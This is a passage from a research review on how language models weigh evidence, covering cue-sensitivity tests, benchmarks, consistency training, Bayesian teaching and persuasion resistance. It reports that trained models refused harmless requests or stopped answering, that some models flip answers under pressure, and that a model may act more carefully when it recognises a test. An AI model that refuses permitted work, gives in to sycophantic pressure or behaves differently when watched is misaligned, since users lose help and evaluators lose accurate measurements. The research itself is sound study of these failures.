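| Preference training | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, version 3.0 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, version 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

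After instruction tuning, the OLMo model already responded strongly to a description of a sound method, and preference training then weakened the response. This counts against the idea that preference training created it. In EoBench, too, instruction-tuned models usually accepted no more false statements than their untuned versions. But the OLMo comparison did not include the model before instruction tuning, so it cannot show that the response came from pretraining.

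Reinforcement learning on checkable answers made the model better at telling a sound method from misapplied jargon. Pradhan and Goley describe this improvement as steady across all the stages, although their figures dip after preference training. Reinforcement learning barely helped the model tell valid statistics from impossible ones. The final advantage of valid over impossible statistics was 0.06, which was statistically distinguishable from zero but only a tenth of the advantage of a sound method over jargon.

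Even a lot of practice in mathematics would not teach a model to check a confidence interval, because in a typical mathematics problem the given numbers are correct and the task is to calculate something from them. A model can get full marks without checking whether the numbers it starts with are possible.

Pradhan and Goley suggest a similar reason why pretraining does not teach this. In published text, the vocabulary of careful analysis is a good sign of a careful source, so models can learn to respond to it. Published statistics, however, are almost always consistent with each other, so a model gains very little by checking them. Even when an article contains an impossible interval, the rest of the text usually treats it as correct, so a model that doubted it would predict the article less well. The hypothesis fits the results, but Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that they didn't directly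 test whether models learn the response from patterns in text.

### How much is instability?

Some effects don't go in the direction seen in humans and have no clear connection to training. Adding images to sentences changed the labels many models gave, but mostly not towards the picture's meaning. The instability explanation predicts this pattern.

Other irrelevant changes do have a consistent direction. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models, now old, on choices between two options. Between 30% and 66% of the choices depended on which option came first. On multiple-choice opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance. An unstable model without a bias would not favour one position so strongly.

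Huang and colleagues point out that behaviour alone cannot show whether a bias comes from a stable feature of a model or from sensitivity to the wording of a prompt. They therefore looked inside two of the models for a pattern of activity that distinguished prompts encouraging a bias from prompts warning against it. Shifting activity away from the biased pattern reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%, which suggests that at least some of the biases have a consistent internal cause.

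*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes an effect that fits none of the three explanations neatly. The researchers gave a Gemma model and a Qwen model multiple-choice questions, each with a predicted answer and a statement of how reliable the predictor was. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time provides no evidence, and one that is never right rules its answer out. Both models shifted substantially towards the predicted answer even in these two cases. They shifted more when the stated reliability was 1% than when it was 5%.

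A model that had learned to trust good sources should have responded to the stated reliability, while an unstable model should have shifted in no particular direction. Perhaps merely mentioning an answer makes a model more likely to give it. That could also help explain why a second copy of a table from the same social media user had such a large effect in Schuster and colleagues' experiments. A tendency to reuse words from the prompt may well come from pretraining, since words often recur within a text, but it does not depend on whether a style is associated with truth.

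### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could separate these explanations by training models from scratch on text in which they control how often each style is accurate. They could write three collections of text. In each one, half of the statements would be formal and half casual, and 70% would be true overall.

| Collection | Formal statements that are true | Casual statements that are true | Likelihood ratio for a formal style |
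|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style more accurate | 90% | 50% | 3.9 |
| Both equally accurate | 70% | 70% | 1 |
| Casual style more accurate | 50% | 90% | 0.43 |

They could then make two copies of each model, using preference training to reward formal answers in one and casual answers in the other. If the sensitivity comes from text, a model's trust in formal statements should depend mainly on which collection it learned from. If it comes from ratings, trust should depend mainly on which style the preference training rewarded. If it is only instability, neither should matter much. The likelihood ratios would also show whether a model gave style the right weight, rather than merely noticing it.

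Krestnikov's experiments, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, show that training on controlled text is feasible at a small scale, though they kept the format fixed and varied only the errors. They also suggest that a model might be unable to detect false statements if those statements all agreed with each other. The collections would therefore need some neutrally styled text that agreed with the true statements, like the extra biographies that Li and colleagues used. The results might not carry over to much larger models, because the preference for newspaper style grew with model size.

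## How to test whether a model weighs evidence properly

Researchers would learn little from training models on controlled text unless they could then measure how well those models weigh evidence. They can use two simple kinds of test, but a model can pass either one and still weigh evidence badly.

An *invariance test* changes only a cue, for example by adding a photograph of macadamias to a report about their botanical family, and the model's answer should stay the same. A *sensitivity test* changes only the content, for example by having the report deny the claim instead of asserting it, and the answer should move in a known direction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted both tests from checks that software engineers use to find bugs. Both can be run without knowing the right answer, because they compare a model's answers with each other.

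A model that ignores everything it reads passes every invariance test. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, accidentally came close to creating such a model. In their game, a chip comes from one of two urns, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. A simulated participant draws another chip from the same urn and reports its colour, truthfully 80% of the time. The model is not told this figure and has to estimate the participant's reliability. An answer of 0.5 means that it treats the report as uninformative.

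One version of GPT-5.6 gave no weight to the report in 34% of sessions when the prompt described the participant as Black, and in 13% when it described the participant as white. When the researchers told the model to treat the description as irrelevant, as an invariance test requires, it gave the report no weight in 63% to 93% of sessions for every group, including participants with no description. If that figure had reached 100%, the description would have made no difference, and the model would have passed the invariance test by ignoring every report.

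A sensitivity test has the opposite weakness, since a model that is swayed by whatever it reads will pass. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether legal content or mere rhetoric persuades models acting as judges. Some of the advocate models received a summary of the arguments from the original case. In all eight comparisons, the advocate with the summary won more often than the one without it. The judges seem to have responded to legal content, but they may also have responded to rhetoric.

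Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that other neural networks were both too sensitive to changes that didn't matter for the task and too insensitive to many that did. Correcting one error can make the other worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that classifiers built to withstand small changes in their input also ignored some changes that should have altered their answers.

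### Two numbers from four prompts

Crossing the two tests solves much of this problem. A researcher writes four versions of a prompt, in which the report either asserts or denies the claim and comes either with a photograph or without one. If L is the log-odds a model gives the claim after reading a version, then

pull of the content = [L(asserts, photo) + L(asserts, plain) − L(denies, photo) − L(denies, plain)] / 2

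pull of the cue = [L(asserts, photo) + L(denies, photo) − L(asserts, plain) − L(denies, plain)] / 2

Suppose the claim about macadamias has a prior probability of 20%, and the likelihood ratio is 3 for a report asserting the claim and 1/3 for a report denying it. The table compares four imaginary models.

| Model | Asserts, plain | Asserts, photo | Denies, plain | Denies, photo | Pull of content (decibans) | Pull of cue (decibans) |
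|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 43% | 43% | 8% | 8% | 9.5 | 0 |
| Treats the photo as a ratio of 1.5 | 43% | 53% | 8% | 11% | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| The same, but gives everything half the weight | 30% | 35% | 13% | 15% | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Ignores everything | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

An invariance test alone would give the last model the same score as the ideal one. It would also make the third model look half as biased as the second. But the third model also responds half as strongly to good evidence, so the photograph still has about 18% as much effect as the report. This is blanket scepticism, whereas selective discounting would reduce the photograph's effect and leave the report's at 9.5.

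As MIST showed, a cue can change many answers without shifting them in one direction on average. A researcher should therefore also report the typical size of the shift, ignoring its direction, and compare it with how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. An overall index such as the Source Preference Index combines the effects of a source's content and its presentation, which only a comparison between versions of the message can separate.

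Measuring log-odds is better than counting changed answers, which can miss the effect of irrelevant evidence. In one problem from *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a 2 kg object travels at 3 m/s around a circle with a radius of 1 m, which requires a force of 18 newtons. The prompt also gives the track wall's temperature, which is irrelevant. A Qwen model wrongly answered 6 newtons whatever the temperature was, but when it was 18 °C, the probability the model gave to the correct answer fell by a factor of about ten.

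### Reliable sources and accurate claims

The example about macadamias assumes known likelihood ratios, which real questions rarely have. Researchers can still test whether better evidence moves a model further than worse evidence. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, did this with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. The model first answers a numerical question, such as how many countries there are in Africa. The researchers then tell it that a named news site gave a particular figure and ask what it thinks now. That figure is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The site is one of 132 that differ in popularity and in reliability, as measured by a composite of published ratings.

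Let P₁ and P₂ be the model's first and second answers, T the truth and C the claimed figure. The benchmark has three measures:

source discernment = ρ(|P₁ − P₂|, reliability of the source)

truth discernment = ρ(|P₁ − P₂|, |P₁ − T| − |C − T|)

correct defence = 1 − P(P₂ ≠ P₁ | P₁ = T, C ≠ T)

Here ρ is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two quantities always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated. The measures express three principles, which the researchers call axioms. A model should change its answer more when the source is reliable, change it more when the claim would bring it closer to the truth, and keep a correct answer when someone contradicts it. Suppose a model says that Africa has 50 countries, when it has 54. A claim of 53 would reduce the error from 4 to 1, an improvement of 3. A claim of 40 would increase the error to 14, which counts as an improvement of −10.

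Ashkinaze and colleagues ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models, the most advanced of which was GPT-5. Source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model. Across all the models, the size of the change correlated weakly with a site's popularity (0.07) and even more weakly with its reliability (0.03). Telling two of the models that they had found the claim through a web search made no significant difference. Truth discernment ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5, and correct defence ranged from 0.53 to 0.92. Larger and newer models generally did better on these two measures but not on source discernment.

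The models could judge the sources to some extent. When prompted to rate each site's reliability first, they gave ratings that had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones. The same prompt told them to update more for reliable sites. The size of their updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with the published ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models partly misjudge sources and partly fail to apply their own judgements. The 0.46 correlation may overstate how well the models applied their ratings, because they rated each site after seeing its claim, and an absurd claim could have lowered both the rating and the update.

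Asking for ratings first improved source discernment. Asking models to decide first whether their original answer was right improved correct defence, and step-by-step reasoning improved two measures related to truth. Describing the task as Bayesian updating in the prompt also improved source discernment, but the models changed their answers too much and abandoned more correct ones.

Correct defence is an invariance test, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Truth discernment is hard to interpret because it also depends on how far each claim is from the model's own answer. Suppose a model always moves halfway from its answer to the claim. If its answer is 50 countries, it moves by 1.5 towards a claim of 53 and by 5 towards a claim of 40. It would get a negative score for moving further towards the worse claim, even though it gives both claims equal weight. A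 model that scores near zero may therefore already be giving less weight to implausible figures. Source discernment is less open to this objection, because the researchers also compared sources that made the same claim about the same question. The more reliable source produced the larger change in only 51% or 52% of these pairs, counting ties as half.

To check whether the principles matter to users, Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 people in the United States who had used chatbots. On a scale from 1 to 9, average agreement was 8.1 for the principle about sources, 7.9 for the one about truth and 7.6 for the one about keeping correct answers. (The first figure comes from only 144 people because the researchers had to correct an example.) Respondents also said they would trust and use a chatbot less if it violated the principles. However, the examples for the last two principles told respondents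 the right answer, which a model weighing a real claim doesn't have. A model that is 90% sure of an answer should become somewhat less sure when a good source contradicts it, even if the answer is correct.

### When a change of wording should matter

An invariance test is valid only if the cue is uninformative. "It is raining" and "someone said that it is raining" differ by only a few words, but a careful reader should give the second less weight. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether models do this, using 15 combinations of model and settings.

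The model read about an everyday scene and gave the probability of some hypothesis about it, then did so again in a separate conversation that included one more sentence. Wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, for example, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Every scene had one added sentence that made the hypothesis more likely and another that made it less likely. Jhang measured

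movement = (probability after the strengthening sentence − probability after the weakening sentence) / 2

When sentences began "Here is something else you learned", all 15 configurations moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. Thirteen of them moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less when the same sentences began "Someone said that". The other two, running gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model, showed no clear difference.

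In a simple case, the urn game used by Arnold and colleagues lets us calculate exactly how much less hearsay should count than direct observation. Suppose 80% of the chips in one urn are red and 20% in the other. Seeing a red chip has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 in favour of the first urn. Someone who tells the truth 80% of the time will report a red chip with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if it came from the first urn, and 0.32 if it came from the second, so the report has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Starting from even odds, a reader should be 80% confident in the first urn after seeing the chip but only 68% confident after hearing the report. Nobody knows how reliable the "someone" in Jhang's prompts is, so there is no exact figure to compare the models' answers with.

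Discounting alone does not explain why the models moved less after hearsay. In the seven configurations that Jhang examined most closely, models also moved in the wrong direction more often after hearsay. For OLMo-2, the share of these moves rose from 16% to 22%. In one case, two college football players are in the middle of a game, and the weakening sentence says the players are all ten years old. A Gemma model lowered its probability for the hypothesis from 80% to 0% when the prompt stated this as a fact, but raised it to 100% when "someone said" it. Dismissing the remark as implausible would have left the probability at 80%. Jhang suggests that models may have learned that people say "someone said" when they doubt what follows, and so treat the phrase as evidence against the claim.

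### Answers that crowd at 0 and 100

Many of the probabilities in Jhang's study were close to 0% or 100%, which makes updates hard to see. If a model's estimate is 100% before it reads a strengthening sentence, the estimate cannot rise. A rise from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by ten, as much as a rise from 50% to 91%, but whole-number answers will show a change of one point or none. An answer of exactly 100% also has infinite log-odds, which makes it unusable for calculating the effect of content or cues.

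Jhang tried asking the model for five estimates with weights and taking their weighted average. The table shows how often the model's answers were at most 5% or at least 95%, and how far they moved.

| Model | Extreme answers: one estimate | Extreme answers: five estimates | Movement: one estimate (points) | Movement: five estimates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
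| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |

The new format reduced extreme answers in all four models, but in the two small ones it also removed much of their response to evidence. A researcher who used it to test cues on OLMo-2 might see the cues lose most of their effect and wrongly conclude that the format had made the model more rational. Jhang makes this point and proposes testing such formats on two sets of cases, one in which the new information should change the model's answer and one in which it shouldn't.

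Answers also vary from one attempt to the next. When Jhang asked the same question twice in the single-estimate format, Qwen3-8B's two answers differed by 9.6 points on average, compared with 2.3 for GPT-6.1-sol. A shift of a few points on one question is therefore no evidence of bias in Qwen3-8B, though an average shift over hundreds of questions can be.

Token probabilities avoid rounding, but they also depend on how an answer is written. In another test from *Confidence Without Cause*, a meter showed a power of 200 watts, which the prompt sometimes gave as 0.2 kilowatts. The probability of the expected answer fell steeply when the prompt used kilowatts, because the model's probability was split between two ways of writing the same value, though its confidence in the value itself had not fallen. An experimenter should add up the probabilities of all correct ways of writing an answer before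 concluding that a belief has changed.

### How large an update should be

Checking only that a model's estimate moves in the right direction is a weak test. A model that goes from 50% to 99% after every piece of supporting evidence, however slight, would do well on Jhang's measure. Real outcomes allow a stricter test, because with a large enough set of them we can tell how much a finding should have changed the odds.

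*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to biology. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains 96,000 hypotheses, such as that a drug makes a certain gene more active in one type of cancer cell. An experiment has already tested each hypothesis, but the model doesn't see the result. It reads up to 16 findings from related experiments and gives the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis. Good's weight of evidence, in decibans, measures how much each finding changes the model's belief. The researchers grouped these updates by size and calculated how much more often the hypothesis proved correct after large upward updates than after updates close to zero. They summarized the comparison with a slope, which is 1 if updates are the right size on average and below 1 if they are too large.

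Every off-the-shelf model had a slope below 1, so all of them overreacted to the findings. The lowest slope was 0.13, for Qwen3 answering without written reasoning. When this model raised the odds tenfold (10 decibans), the outcomes justified raising them only by a factor of about 1.35 (1.3 decibans). Starting from 50%, it would go to 91% instead of about 57%. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 overreacted less.

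The models' final probabilities were also poor. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it didn't. Since half of the hypotheses were supported, always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, and neither model did significantly better than that. Both did have useful knowledge, since given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, each would assign the higher probability to the supported one about three times out of four. Part of the problem was that their probabilities were too low overall. This may have been reasonable, since most hypotheses of this kind might well be false, and the researchers had chosen these so that exactly half were supported. The slope largely avoids this issue because it compares updates that started from similar probabilities.

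The benchmark can also show which findings a model overvalues. In the drug experiments, Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to summaries of activity across the whole genome than to specific measurements, although biologists consider the summaries only indirectly relevant. Some models also gave different answers when the same findings came in a different order, even though the order had no evidential value.

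EDB-Bio presents its findings as short, standardized summaries, so it provides little evidence about the effects of vivid or confident writing. But researchers could use it to build a much better test of such cues. They could write up the same findings once in plain language and once in confident language, then compare the effect of the wording with the effect that the outcomes justify. This would need care, because a confident summary of a weak result may also misstate that result.

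### Familiar claims and familiar tests

Many experiments on cues such as photographs, including EoBench, use false claims to which the model already assigns a very low probability. This makes scoring easy but can hide a bias, because a photograph that changes the model's answer to a claim it rates 45% likely may not change its answer to one it rates near zero. Photographs can therefore have no effect on a model's answers about capital cities but still bias its answers about a new company. Using claims about invented people and places avoids this problem because the model has no prior information about them, though it may treat obvious fiction differently from news.

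Models may also have seen the test questions in training. Jhang's scenes come from a dataset published in 2020, and EDB-Bio uses published biological data, so a model might remember some results rather than infer them. Ashkinaze and colleagues tried to limit this by including obscure statistics, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. Rewriting old questions also helps, as the edited versions of the Linda problem showed. The labels in a dataset can also be wrong. People who checked the 2020 dataset for its creators judged that about 9% of the "weakening" sentences made the hypothesis more likely.

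A harder problem is that a model might recognize that it is being tested. Prompts that name a source, state a figure and ask "What do you think now?" don't look much like ordinary requests, and a model may be more careful with them than with a web page it reads while planning a holiday. The apparent purpose of a prompt can affect how models respond, as it did when Pradhan and Goley told models to review a message instead of using it. Researchers could check for this by placing the same cue in an ordinary task, where the model's choice depends on the claim but nobody asks whether the claim is true. If the cue has much more influence there than in the explicit test, the explicit test underestimates how much the cue usually influences the model.

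## How models could be trained to weigh evidence properly

Instructions alone have had mixed success in making models weigh evidence better. Asking models to check statistics made some of them trust even good statistics less. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues found that warning models about a bias greatly reduced their preference for the first option in a list. The warnings made little difference on problems where the way information is presented can mislead, and they slightly worsened judgements of probability. Researchers have therefore also tried using further training to change how models respond to evidence.

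### Consistency training

*Consistency training* teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tried it on GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete. The model first answered plain multiple-choice questions. The researchers then added a remark to each question in which the user suggested a randomly chosen option. Finally, they trained the model to respond to the new prompt as it had to the plain one, by minimizing the average of

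loss = −ln P(original response | prompt with the cue)

Nobody has to know the right answers, because the model supplies its own targets.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt favoured it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of answers, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model had extra training on its own answers to plain prompts.

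| Cue | Original model | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The training reduced the effect of several cues the model had not practised on. It did little to reduce the effect of bad arguments or the order of answers, and rewording a question changed the model's answers as much as before. Chua and colleagues suggest that the effect of order is harder to reduce because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to ignore. The model may have learned to disregard remarks that point to an answer, rather than irrelevant features in general. If so, the same training might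 not help it ignore a decorative photograph.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to newer models and added a version that works on a model's internal activity. It minimizes the average of

loss = ‖h(prompt with the cue) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

Here h is the activity of the model being trained, and h₀ is the activity of the original model. The average covers all layers and the words at the end that both versions of the prompt share.

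Training on responses raised the share of questions on which Gemma 3 27B avoided a user's wrong suggestion from 67.8% to 79.5%, and training on internal activity raised it to 80.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had less room to improve, went from 86.0% to 89.2% with the first method and 86.7% with the second. Its accuracy on ordinary exam questions fell slightly, from 90.3% to 89.1% and 87.8% respectively. Training it instead on answers written by GPT-3.5 lowered its accuracy to 66.4%, so it helps to use the model's own answers.

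### When consistency training preserves an error

If a model wrongly believes that macadamias and peaches belong to the same family, consistency training will teach it to keep giving that answer when a cue appears. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make a model consistently unsafe. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, they used only examples in which the model had refused the plain request. A similar filter for factual questions would require knowing the right answers, and not needing them is one of the method's main advantages.

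The method also assumes that the cue is uninformative. On Mammen and colleagues' medical questions, endorsements from a physician who is right 90% of the time would have raised their DeepSeek model's accuracy from about 54% to about 85%. Training the model to ignore endorsements would undo that gain.

The choice of examples can make a cue informative during training. Chua and colleagues suggested options at random, so a suggestion was no more or less likely to be right than any other option. In Irpan and colleagues' examples, the user always preferred a wrong answer, so a model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests. Both teams tested only wrong suggestions, so their main results don't show whether a model ignores suggestions or has learned to reject them.

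There is some evidence that models learn to disregard too much. After consistency training on responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 2.9% of the harmful requests in one jailbreak test, down from 67.8%. But it also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. The share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on one test and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of the drop in harmless requests answered to how they selected the final model, and expect that adding examples of such requests would help.

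For factual claims, the equivalent would be to add pairs in which the answer should change. For example, the model should change its answer when shown a photograph of a botanist's classification table, but not when shown a stock photograph of macadamias. Schuster and colleagues partly followed this principle when they trained a model to resist the influence of repeated text while preserving its preferences between sources.

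### Learning from an ideal reasoner

A model can learn from a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, rather than from its own earlier answers. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which an assistant recommends flights to a simulated user over five rounds. In each round, the assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which one the user wanted.

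A user may strongly or weakly prefer high or low values of each flight feature, or not care about it, which gives 624 possible users (leaving out one who cares about none of them). The ideal assistant starts by treating all these users as equally likely and updates after each choice. For example, if the flights differed only in price and the user took the cheapest, the assistant would rule out the 250 users who prefer high prices.

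The researchers compared two kinds of training. In one, the model imitated an assistant that always knew which flight the user wanted. In the other, called *Bayesian teaching*, it imitated the ideal assistant, including its wrong guesses. They trained the models only on flights but also tested them on hotels and on real products from a simulated online shop. The table gives last-round accuracy for, in order, the original model, the model trained on right answers, and the model trained on the ideal assistant's guesses. Random guessing on the flight task would give 33%, and the ideal assistant reached 81%.

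| Model | Flights | Hotels | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 / 61 / 76% | 37 / 53 / 66% | 54 / 61 / 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 / 62 / 75% | 41 / 56 / 65% | 59 / 63 / 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 / 53 / 68% | 36 / 48 / 59% | 43 / 66 / 69% |

The models learned more from the ideal assistant's guesses, even when these were wrong, than from right answers. In the first round, the assistant knows nothing about the user, so a model can't tell from the prompt why the right answer is right. The ideal assistant always makes the guess that the evidence so far supports, so a model can learn how to get from the evidence to the guess.

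Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that without such training, models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That rule worked fairly well when Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated users with 500 real people, many of whom preferred cheap flights. But the original models still did not improve from round to round, while the trained ones did.

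In a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trained models had learned more than how to imitate the answers. They found that the Gemma model trained on the ideal assistant's guesses agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on right answers. They then altered each model's internal representation of what the user wanted and checked whether its recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The first model responded correctly 77% of the time and the second 52%, which is close to chance. Both models represented the user's preferences to some degree, but only the first clearly used that representation to choose a flight. Similarly, models that noticed an impossible statistic but still relied on it did not act on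 what they represented.

The flight task doesn't teach a model to discount anything, because every choice by a simulated user is honest and relevant. A researcher could change this by building an ideal reasoner for short reports with known likelihood ratios, such as 3 for a report's assertion and 1 for its photograph. The model would then learn to answer 43% with or without the photograph. Training on flights transferred to shopping, which gives some reason to hope that this training would carry over to ordinary web pages, where nobody knows the exact ratios.

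### Accepting good arguments and resisting bad ones

Real conversations contain both misleading arguments and useful corrections. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on both. They had two small models discuss trivia questions, generating several alternative replies at each turn, so that each discussion branched like a tree. They scored each reply by

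score = 1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all direct replies to it

A right answer scores 3 if it leads to two more right answers and there are no further replies. A reply that says only "I disagree" can also score well if it leads the discussion to the right answer.

The researchers paired alternative replies that gave different answers and trained models to prefer the one with the higher score. They first trained the model to produce the better replies, then minimized

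loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^(−m))]

m = β × {ln[P(better) / P₀(better)] − ln[P(worse) / P₀(worse)]}

P is the probability the model assigns to a reply, P₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage of training, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more likely relative to the worse one. It has the same form as the loss for training a reward model, but needs no separate reward model.

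Examples of resisting a wrong answer were more common than examples of accepting a right one, so the researchers removed some to balance the two. They also trained models on only one kind of example. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Average of the two | Adopted misinformation in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% | 60.8% |
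| Only accepting | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% | 85.8% |
| Only resisting | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% | 15.1% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% | 22.7% |

Training only to resist persuasion made the model stubborn, and in some runs it refused to answer questions at all. It still did best on the misinformation test, so a researcher who looked only at that test would have picked the worst model overall. The trade-off was more direct in the smaller Mistral 7B, where this training raised the share of right answers the model kept from 25.3% to 64.7% but lowered the share of corrections it accepted from 65.6% to 22.4%.

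Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined when a small Llama model with balanced training changed its answer. This depended mainly on how probable the model considered its current answer and the proposed one. How confident each speaker sounded did not significantly predict a change. This is encouraging, but they did not report the same analysis for the untrained model, so it doesn't show that the training reduced the influence of confidence. The result also suggests a weakness, because a model that switches to whichever answer it already finds more plausible may reject strong evidence for a surprising truth and accept a plausible falsehood.

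### Resistance to repeated persuasion

A model may keep its correct answer after one misleading message but change it after the fourth. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, gave six older models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, then sent up to four messages supporting the wrong answer. After each message, they asked the question again outside the conversation so that this check could not affect later answers. They used the token probabilities to determine the model's answer.

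GPT-4o-mini avoided switching from a right answer to a wrong one on 71.7% of the questions, compared with 3.5% for Llama 3.2 3B. Larger models were not always more resistant, since Qwen 2.5 scored 49.3% with 7 billion parameters and 32.5% with 72 billion.

People often hold their views more firmly after reflecting on how sure they are, so the researchers asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. This lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 18.7 percentage points on average, while Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B often became more resistant. Stated confidence tended to decline before a model changed its answer, so it might still serve as a warning sign if developers collected it outside the main conversation.

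The researchers then trained each model on 400 examples in which a model had given in, teaching it to identify the persuasive tactic and keep its answer. They compared this with simply instructing models to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The table shows resistance in this second experiment, which used different test examples.

| Model | No defence | Instruction | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
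| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Training barely helped the Llama models, and the instruction worked better than training in three of the six models. Every message argued for a wrong answer, so GPT-4o-mini may have reached 98.6% just by refusing to change its answers. The tactics also included logical arguments and statistical evidence, and a model that learns to treat these as manipulation may reject them even when they are sound. The Llama model that was trained only to resist persuasion rejected most corrections.

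### Scoring probabilities

The persuasion experiments count answers as right or wrong, which gives a model little reason to distinguish a probability of 53% from one of 99%. A scoring rule can reward the probability itself. A *proper scoring rule* is one under which a model gets the highest expected score by reporting the probability it actually considers correct. In the quadratic rule, a model that reports p scores 1 − (1 − p)² if the claim is true and 1 − p² if it is false. If the correct probability is q, the expected score is

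1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when p = q. For a claim with a probability of 43%, a model that reports 43% has an expected score of 0.755. Its expected score falls to 0.745 if a photograph leads it to report 53%, and to 0.43 if it reports 100%. If the rule instead gave a score of p when the claim is true and 1 − p when it is false, the model would get its highest expected score by reporting 0%, so training would push it towards extreme answers.

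*Everything Is Prediction* points out that ordinary pretraining already uses a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability given to the next token. But that rule scores predictions of what people write. A model can score well by predicting that writers will repeat a common myth, even if it doesn't give the myth a low probability of being true.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to reward probabilities directly. Their tasks involved tables of data, weather descriptions and artificial clinical notes, all generated so that the researchers knew the true probability. The reward was

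1 − (reported probability − true probability)²

In most real settings, people eventually learn whether a claim was true but never learn its exact probability. The formula for the expected score shows that scoring against outcomes rewards the same report, on average, as scoring against the exact probability, though individual scores are noisier.

The training made Qwen3-8B's reported probabilities more accurate in all three tasks. Its decisions, such as whether to issue a hail warning, improved much less when the researchers asked for them separately. Rewarding only good decisions improved the decisions but barely improved the probabilities. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. Using half of the examples to train each skill improved both. A model trained only to give the right verdict on claims could likewise give better verdicts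 while photographs still shifted its probabilities.

### Fluent falsehoods and clumsy truths

A model trained with a proper scoring rule alone can still learn to rely on style. If fluent claims in the training data are usually true, the model gets a better score by treating fluency as evidence of truth.

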